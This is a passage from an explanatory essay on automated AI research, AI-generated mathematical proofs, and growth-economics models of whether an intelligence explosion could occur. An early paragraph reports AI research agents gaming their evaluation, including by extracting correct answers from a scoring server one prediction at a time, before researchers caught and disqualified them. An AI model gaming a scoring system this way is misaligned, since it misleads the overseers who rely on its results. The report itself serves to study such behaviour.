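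Vague human direction helped the agents in this project, but detailed direction made their results worse. Each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. When the team prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results, the agents rushed into full-scale experiments. Without prescribed steps, they first ran small tests to see whether an idea's premise held.

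People also had to judge the results, or the project would have reported some excellent scores for methods that did not solve the research problem. In the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and used that answer. In the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the data resistant to cheating but had predicted none of these tricks. They caught and disqualified the entries.

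Results on new material were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, both well above the scores of the researchers' own methods. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training systems, the score improved by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The team tried only one idea at that scale and suspects that its implementation was at fault. But it also found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they work with, so a score on a small model can't establish whether a method will also improve a production model.

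### Who did what in two proofs

In mathematics it is easier to see who contributed what, because posing a problem, having the idea, checking the proof and writing it up are fairly separate jobs. Two results from late 2026 involved very little human thought, though people still had a part in each.

The first concerns finding a network's "minimum spanning tree". Given a set of towns and the cost of a cable between each pair that could be linked, this is the cheapest set of cables that joins them all. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for one for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three authors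 credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". People posed the problem, and the three authors verified the AI's argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

In the second case, AI did more of the work. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, which makes the axis an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem is whether every transformation in a large class, acting on an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space, has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones, which are the zero point and the whole space. In the 1980s mathematicians found transformations without one in more general spaces, but the question for Hilbert spaces stayed open. In December 2026 Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that answers it by constructing a transformation with only the trivial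 invariant subspaces. The paper is five pages long, which Antipov (2026) contrasts with the problem's long history in the headline *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research").

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes who did what. An internal Claude model produced both the paper and a formal proof that a computer can check. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The auditors independently rebuilt the formal proof, and it passed three proof-checking programs. The mathematician Cătălin Badea then published a walkthrough for human readers.

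Even the checking was mostly automatic, but the programs couldn't establish whether the formal statement was the right one. They would also have accepted a proof about the more general spaces, from which mathematicians would have learned nothing new. The auditors therefore unpacked every definition in the statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. That took some human judgement, but far less than checking the proof by hand.

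Both results show that AI can find a method that experts had missed, but not that it can find a good new question, because people had posed both problems long before, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes another example, the problem of how many colours it takes to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 a proof that at least five are needed relied on a specially constructed arrangement of 1,581 points. OpenAI later raised the minimum to six with a proof that adapted a concept from a different line of work on the problem. When Gasarch heard of the result, he assumed that AI had searched for a larger arrangement, but the proof needed no such search.

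In some earlier projects, people did more than pose the problem. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find new attacks on two cryptographic methods, one of them a weakened version of a widely used cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Willison (2026) reproduces some of the researchers' instructions. In one, they explained that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and in another they refused to let the model change the target.

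In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, after "some encouraging prompts" overcame its scepticism about its own finding. By late November, Aaronson notes, Anthropic had released a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

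Telling a model not to give up contributes no mathematical idea, yet the results might not have come without it. This is a form of direction, but it takes little skill, and a simple program could presumably send the same messages. If this is all that AI needs from people, the number of human researchers will not limit its progress.

A shortage of good new questions wouldn't hold mathematics back for some time, because people have left many problems open. Those problems could run out, though, and good questions are valuable in themselves. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and researchers spent years on it because Subhash Khot had seen that the question was worth asking.

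### Whether research taste is one more skill

Researchers call the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing "research taste". Anthropic uses the term to cover picking important problems, spotting doubtful results and knowing when to abandon an approach. Few dispute that the best human researchers still have more of it than AI, but people disagree about whether that will last.

AI models may be too confident in existing methods partly because they learn from published work, which mostly leaves out failure. Trehan and Chopra quote Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who often saw this overconfidence when they used GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sawhney and Sellke were not surprised, because mathematical papers rarely explain why the obvious approach doesn't work. Human researchers learn this by trying the approach and failing, which can take a month.

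Automated research could supply the missing record of failures. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents logged every failed idea and that later agents could train on those logs. The colouring proof also suggests that by late 2026 AI was less likely to default to the obvious method. So the lack of published failures seems to be a temporary obstacle in fields where AI can run its own experiments. It could last longer in fields where each failure takes years and requires a laboratory.

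*When AI builds itself* suggests that taste may follow the path of other abilities that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The comparison offers only limited support, because the internet is full of jokes and people's reactions to them, whereas a researcher chooses only a few major problems in a career and may wait years to learn whether they chose well. The improvement on the 129 moments is better evidence, but it covers only decisions whose consequences appeared within a session. Nobody has run a comparable test in which AI and experienced researchers each choose problems and others follow up both sets of choices.

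Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether AI needs taste to do research, or just a diversity of ideas, if only the final result counts. An idea that sounds elegant can do worse than a crude one. When the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded sensible failed, and the agents did much worse than when they developed ideas as they went along. Agents that can run hundreds of cheap experiments can find out which ideas work instead of guessing.

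The argument that running many experiments can make up for a lack of research taste is persuasive where each experiment takes few resources and the score can be trusted. It is much less persuasive for a training run that uses a large part of a company's chips, since nobody can try a hundred of those and keep the best. The method that failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4 had looked excellent on small models. Taste is most valuable where a wrong guess wastes a lot of resources, and running more experiments can't replace it there.

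Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through brilliant insights. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This requires less taste, but it still requires deciding what to scale up. Anthropic adds that AI progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person would be directing far more work.

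Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, imagines a similar future for mathematics. In messages that Aaronson published the day after OpenAI's release, she complained that the proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. But she thought mathematics might become heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas. In that future, human direction would still be valuable, and innovation would still depend on how many people are good at directing research.

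Anthropic considers it possible that more compute and data can't give AI the judgement of a great researcher, and that this would take a new idea about how to build AI. Even then, humans might not keep their advantage for long, because finding that idea would be a problem in AI research, and people would have a great deal of automated help with it.

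## How automated research could speed itself up

Even if AI acquires good research judgement and can do everything needed to improve AI, progress would accelerate only if the fourth premise holds, which is that each advance speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. A short equation from growth economics expresses this condition precisely.

### The equation for new ideas

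Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then

New ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

"New ideas per year" means how much A rises in a year. The full version also has a constant that sets the units, but it doesn't affect what follows.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the flow of ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling the flow of ideas takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

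The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find as A grows. If β is 0, a research team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage gains shrink. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

US corn yields are an example of β close to 1. According to an essay published by the OECD, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Yields went from around 100 bushels to around 150, so their annual growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so by their standard ideas about corn got harder to find. Critics who prefer to count bushels disagree, although both measures are consistent with the same β.

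Dividing the equation by A turns it into a growth rate:

Growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

As A rises, the second term falls, so growth stays steady only if R keeps rising. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires 41 percent more research effort to keep growth at the same rate. With β at 1.25, it requires 2.4 times the previous effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls the ratio λ/β the "returns to research effort" and writes it as r. When growth is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

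### What human research suggests about r

Bloom and colleagues' figures give very different values of r for different kinds of research. In chip making, the number of researchers has grown 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is just over four doublings of effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so, which puts r at roughly 5.

US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about four and a half doublings. Even if productivity grew as fast as output per person, at around 2 percent a year, it doubled only a little more than twice. So r, the number of productivity doublings per doubling of research effort, is at most about a half.

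Dividing one growth rate by another is a crude way to estimate r, and Erdil and colleagues show how misleading it can be. They studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day, which grew by 23 percent a year. The program's efficiency, meaning how little computation it needs to reach a given playing strength, grew by 55 percent a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 2.4. When they instead fitted the equation to the detailed record, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

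The simple ratio works only once effort and efficiency are both growing steadily, which had not happened with Stockfish. A threefold error could change the conclusion about many technologies, though an r of 5 for chips would still be above 1 even if it were overstated by that much.

The figure for the whole economy has a more basic problem. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on US productivity. A poor measure of effort or productivity would produce the same result even if research were effective. Still, the result leaves the argument's first premise, that research effort produces innovation, with less support from national statistics than its role in growth theory might suggest. The chess data do link effort to progress, although developers may also have run more tests when they saw promising ideas.

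### When AI supplies the effort

Now let AI do all the research and keep the number of chips fixed. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can do about twice as much research, either by running more AI researchers or by running better ones. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so A can take the place of R in the equation:

Growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β (r > 1), stays steady if they are equal (r = 1) and slows down if λ is smaller (r < 1). This threshold plays the same role as the one in Yudkowsky's reactor.

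The table shows how many months each of the first four doublings of efficiency would take if λ is 1 and the first takes a year. The last column shows what would happen if a fixed number of people did the research instead.

| β | r | AI does the research | A fixed number of people do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | 12, 28.5, 68, 161 |

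In the top row, each doubling by AI takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

Even in the bottom row, the loop would let AI raise efficiency eightfold in 43 months, while a fixed number of people would need nine years. Research can therefore go much faster than before without accelerating, so a burst of progress would not show that r is above 1.

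Ideas get harder to find in every row, so the evidence from Bloom and colleagues does not settle whether automated research would accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the work by Eth and Davidson that introduced ASARA, answers the usual objection by arguing that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Chips illustrate this, since each doubling took far more researchers than before, yet r was well above 1. But the argument only shows that acceleration is possible. If AI software resembled the US economy more than it resembled chips, the loop would slow down, and existing estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

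The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so that r is again 2 but the gap is smaller. The first four doublings now take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes about 75 months instead of 41. Duplicated work can therefore make acceleration much more gradual even if r stays the same.

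The threshold of 1 also applies only if research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, which is that the product of r and two other elasticities must exceed 1. The other two are how much AI's capabilities improve when efficiency rises by 1 percent, and how much research effort rises when capabilities improve by 1 percent. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only 41 percent, for example, r would have to be above 2.

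Fixing the number of chips, by contrast, tends to understate acceleration, because it leaves out ways that AI could increase its own computing power. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. The equation here covers only software. With the other two loops included, progress could accelerate even if r for software were below 1.

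### Why full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion

Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute this because it treats full automation as sufficient.

The bottom row of the table shows that self-improvement doesn't always accelerate. AI does all the research and each version designs a better one without end, as Good described, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. Full automation creates the loop by making research effort depend on AI's own efficiency, but it doesn't ensure that λ is larger than β.

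A defender of Good could reply that β would be lower for a machine far cleverer than any person, because it would find ideas that people never could. That may be right, but it is an extra claim about how research works and needs its own evidence.

### Infinity in the equation and limits in the world

If r is 2, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 41 months, which is impossible for any real technology. The twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, far too short to train a large model and test whether the new method works. Efficiency also has a ceiling, because training a useful model always takes some computation.

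The infinity comes from assuming that λ and β never change. The equation might describe the first several doublings well but fail by the hundredth, just as a formula for bacterial growth in a dish fails when the food runs out. Davidson and Houlden therefore include a finite distance to the "effective limits" of software in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They study, among other questions, how much progress would speed up when AI first took over the research and how far it could go before reaching those limits.

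Acceleration could also end well before ideas run out in AI research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". One cause is that some parts have little room to improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip.

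A spurt can also end because AI improves only one of several necessary steps. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 percent, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it by 49.5 percent. However efficient that process becomes, overall efficiency can't double unless the other improves too.

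A limited run of fast doublings could still be very important. In the example with r at 2, doublings five to ten would take a total of nine months and raise efficiency 64-fold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model. At that average pace, a 64-fold gain would take about four and a half years.

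The gains would remain after the acceleration ended. The growth rate would keep rising until r fell to 1. Progress would then slow from that peak, but AI researchers would already be far more capable or numerous than at the start. The number of doublings before r drops below 1 therefore matters more than whether the equation leads to infinity.

### Results for partial automation

The scenarios so far assume that AI does either none of the research or all of it. Aghion and colleagues also model what happens when it does only some. In their main model, doing more of one research task can't fully make up for doing too little of another. For example, a laboratory with unlimited data analysis still needs somebody to run the experiments.

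If AI takes over some research tasks and then no more, researchers can concentrate on the rest. New ideas arrive faster for a while, and the economy ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had. But as long as β is above 0, growth eventually returns to its old rate, because machines become plentiful and the number of researchers again limits progress.

The result changes if automation continues. Suppose AI takes over 5 percent of the tasks people still do every year. A constant number of researchers then works on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of researchers per task grows exponentially. In the model, this has the same effect as a growing research workforce. Long-run growth is higher than it would be without automation, but it settles at a steady rate. Continuing automation could therefore keep growth going after the research workforce stops expanding, which resembles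 the "business as usual" scenario Jones described.

Once machines do every research task, the number of researchers no longer limits progress. Unlike the fixed stock of chips in the earlier example, the number of machines can grow as the economy gets richer. Better ideas raise output, the extra output is used to build more machines, and the machines find more ideas. The equations reach infinite income in finite time if β is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues prove, but not if β is 1 or more. This threshold is the same as in the earlier equation with λ at 1, so their result also contradicts Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

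They distinguish this outcome from a milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but income is finite at every date. The milder explosion happens in their model if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady rate.

Surprisingly, an explosion can also happen while people still do some of the research. This requires a different assumption about how tasks combine, namely that 1 percent more machine work always raises the output of research by the same percentage, however scarce people's work becomes. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, b the share of research tasks that machines do, and σ (sigma) the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. The equations reach infinity in finite time if

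σ/(1−a) × b/β > 1

If machines do half of both kinds of task and β is 0.5, the condition is met whenever σ is above 0.5. On this assumption, AI could set off an explosion long before it became AGI in the growth sense.

Aghion and colleagues have a good reason to prefer their main model, in which a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. If machine work could replace human work even more easily than in the explosive case above, building more machines would produce explosive growth without further automation. Two centuries of investment in machines have not produced such growth. The argument is weaker against the intermediate assumption, where explosive growth still depends on how many tasks machines do.

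Partial automation could even reduce innovation. In another of their models, each innovation has two steps, and machines can do only the first. As AI speeds up that step, new products replace old ones sooner, so a company has less time to profit from each. In the extreme case, the reward for the human part of the work falls to zero, companies stop paying for it and innovation fades. That result depends on the profit motive, so it applies less to research that governments or charities fund.

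### Whether AI would face the same difficulty

All estimates of β from past decades describe research by people. Applying them to AI assumes that ideas would get harder for AI to find at the same rate. Whether they would depends on why ideas get harder for people to find.

One explanation is that researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute anything new. A person can absorb only so much, so scientists train for longer and specialise more narrowly. Aghion and colleagues point out that this burden may not restrain an AI that can take in a much larger share of existing knowledge. Copies of a trained model also don't need to be trained again. To the extent that the burden of learning explains the historical record, β could be lower for AI than for people.

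The other explanation for why research has become harder is that people find the easy ideas first, as fishermen empty a pond. Aghion and colleagues write that AI might be a better fisherman but "wouldn't change what is in the pond". It would find the remaining ideas sooner and then face the same shortage. If this is the main reason, estimates from human research are a better guide to AI research, and a cleverer researcher would not be enough to push r above 1.

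## Whether better AI software alone could sustain the acceleration

New chips take years to design, manufacture and install, but an AI company can start using a better training method almost at once. So if AI research could keep accelerating without more chips, it would accelerate much faster than if it had to wait for new hardware. Researchers call this scenario a "software intelligence explosion", where "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including training algorithms, model designs, data, and the programs that turn a model into an agent.

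Holding the stock of chips fixed tests whether the loop could sustain itself without new ones, though in reality companies would keep buying them. In the basic model, the loop could sustain itself if r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, is above 1.

### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Eth and Davidson, estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI has enough chips to generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses on a task that takes a human researcher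 a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models.

A workforce of that size would speed research up, but the speed-up would continue to grow only if research capacity rose faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, illustrates Eth and Davidson's argument. Erdil and colleagues report that efficiency in this field doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Their figures imply that the number of people publishing on it grew by about 60 percent every nine months. If AI did the research, each doubling of efficiency would double the research that the same chips could do. An increase of 60 percent would be enough to keep up the pace, so the surplus would make the next doubling quicker.

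Eth and Davidson drew on several areas of AI and computer science and found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so they concluded that r is probably above 1. Their measure may understate progress, because efficiency is easiest to measure when a new system does the same job as an old one. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run an image-recognition system of a given accuracy fell 18-fold. ChatGPT's advantage over GPT-3.5, the model that OpenAI adapted to make it, is much harder to quantify.

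### Why the estimates of r are so uncertain

Eth and Davidson relied heavily on the work of Erdil and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill later applied a similar method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
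| Programs that solve logic problems | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

All the central estimates are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend well below it. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish, for which Erdil and colleagues had much better data, was 0.83.

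For each field in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, its average rate over several years. They began with a loose assumption that put r anywhere from 0.03 to 38, then used the figure to narrow that range. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but a single figure can't show whether the equation describes the field correctly.

The measure of research effort is also weak. Both teams counted publications or their authors, but new ideas often come from outside the field being counted. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which modern language models use and which owe a lot to work in computer vision. The true r is higher than the estimate if the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number of counted ones, and lower if it grew faster. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates for AI measure how much compute developers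 need to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute a finished model uses.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a method that doesn't depend on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just below 1.

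The same two-thirds share creates a bigger problem for the software-only loop. If experimental compute stayed fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise total research effort by only 26 percent. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 3, and none of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is close to that. The case for acceleration depends less on the historical record than on how much a shortage of compute would hold back a vast number of AI researchers.

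### How fast and how far it might go

Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical estimates of r down because experiments need compute, and up because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their adjusted range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

They then simulated what would happen if AI replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Besides r, the result depends on two quantities. One is how much software progress speeds up when the AI researchers start work, which they put at between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. The other is how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. They estimate that training efficiency could rise about 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do, and that the limits lie between a million-fold and 10 million billion-fold. They acknowledge that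 the upper part of that range involves a lot of guesswork.

In about 60 percent of the simulations, AI made more than three years of progress in less than one year, and in about 20 percent it made more than ten. A "year of progress" means the combined progress from software and compute in a year at the recent pace. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from ChatGPT.

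The three-year result comes more from the initial jump than from the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software progress at eight times its usual pace would deliver four years of overall progress in a year even if r were exactly 1. Someone who accepts the estimate of the initial jump should therefore expect dramatic progress for a year or so after full automation, even if they think r is slightly below 1. Fitting ten years of progress into one generally requires both that progress keeps accelerating and that software is far from its limits.

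Davidson and Houlden calculate that the scenario in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80 percent of their simulations. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-only explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Chan and colleagues did a simpler calculation, averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates and assuming no other bottlenecks. In their calculation, progress became ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, the average they used for λ, which describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment, is 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas, which is hard to believe because people and AIs sometimes duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same increases the time from 17 months to about 23.

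### More researchers or better ones

In all these models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI does per chip, from capability, which determines how many research tasks it can do at all.

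A software explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company can run ever more AI researchers, but they still can't do the remaining tasks, so the speed at which people do them limits progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to handle all of them. As in one of the models by Aghion and colleagues, AI never has to automate research completely, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking quickly.

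Tadepalli estimated the return for capability from data on how long a software task can be before AI usually fails at it. The estimate was 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency was 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements would be especially useful.

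The 49 percent is not an overall probability, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### Whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop

If AI made research ideas plentiful while the compute for testing them stayed fixed, most ideas would go untested. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from data how well researchers' work can substitute for compute.

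They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies can easily use compute in place of employees, they should have shifted heavily towards compute, and they did. Each 1 percent change in the relative price went with a 2.6 percent change in compute per employee. A figure above 1 means that the two are good substitutes, in which case the loop can accelerate whenever r is above 1.

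But companies might have bought that compute because informative experiments got larger as their best models grew, since a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of *near-frontier* experiments a company could run. The figure fell to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers can't replace experiments at all. In that case, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

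The data can't settle which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the near-frontier result could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu admit.

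Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if they must keep up with the company's best models, because the company uses the same algorithms to improve those models. A stronger reply is that AI might keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, which researchers already do to some extent. Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions.

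A compute bottleneck might still leave room for a lot of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which compute and researchers are only moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That limit rules out endless acceleration, but it is close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial jump.

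Ho and Whitfill suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. This would be better evidence than any of the company data. But the most useful version would need experiments as large as the biggest training runs, which few organisations can afford.

### Whether better algorithms need bigger models

Past improvements in algorithms came while companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of those improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, for instance, brought large gains at high levels of training compute but small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that efficiency in the main phase of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, improved 2.5-fold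 a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only until their quality matches the amount of training compute. If compute is fixed at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds no capability until the company gets more chips.

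The estimates of r would then be too high for a world with fixed compute. As a rough guide, if progress slowed from the rate for the largest models to the rate for small ones, r would fall by more than half, so an estimate of 1.9 would become 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would work well with it. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would instead look for algorithms that work well with the compute it has, as university laboratories with small budgets do now. That seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Until someone does, the pattern is a good reason to lower estimates of r, though not by any precise amount.

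### Whether training takes too long

A company has to train a new model before the model can help with research, and Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed for one cycle of AI improvement the "generation time". He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. This requirement does not appear in the usual equations because they treat improvement as continuous.

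A fixed generation time would still allow enormous growth. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles AI's capability, the next triples it, the next quadruples it, and so on. After eight generations, or two years, capability would be more than 360,000 times as high. This growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would not become infinite in a finite time.

Ord also shows that faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity, even when improvement is continuous. In the usual equation with r above 1, each tenfold rise in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. If each tenfold rise instead adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. Existing data are much too poor to show which pattern holds. The difference matters mainly for forecasts that depend on a singularity at a particular date,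 and Ord concludes that such a singularity is somewhat less likely than recent models suggest.

Training time is probably the weakest of the objections to a large burst of progress. If efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, or split the gain between a better model and a shorter run. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their model in which companies shorten training this way, and their main conclusions held. Companies can also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Neither method can reduce the time between generations to zero, and Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once companies can't shorten it further.

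### Whether the progress really comes from data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, better ideas might not be enough, because someone would have to keep supplying better data. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think that filtering out poor text before training probably gives a one-time boost. Tasks and feedback for later stages of training are more promising, since AI could help design them.

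According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of human text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But AI can learn mathematics and coding by making many attempts and finding out which succeed. Much of AI research suits this approach, because a program can measure whether a change makes training faster. In biology, the equivalent feedback may come from a slow and expensive experiment. A shortage of data is therefore a stronger argument against rapid progress in all of AI's abilities than against a loop confined to AI research.

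### Whether the present loop is too weak

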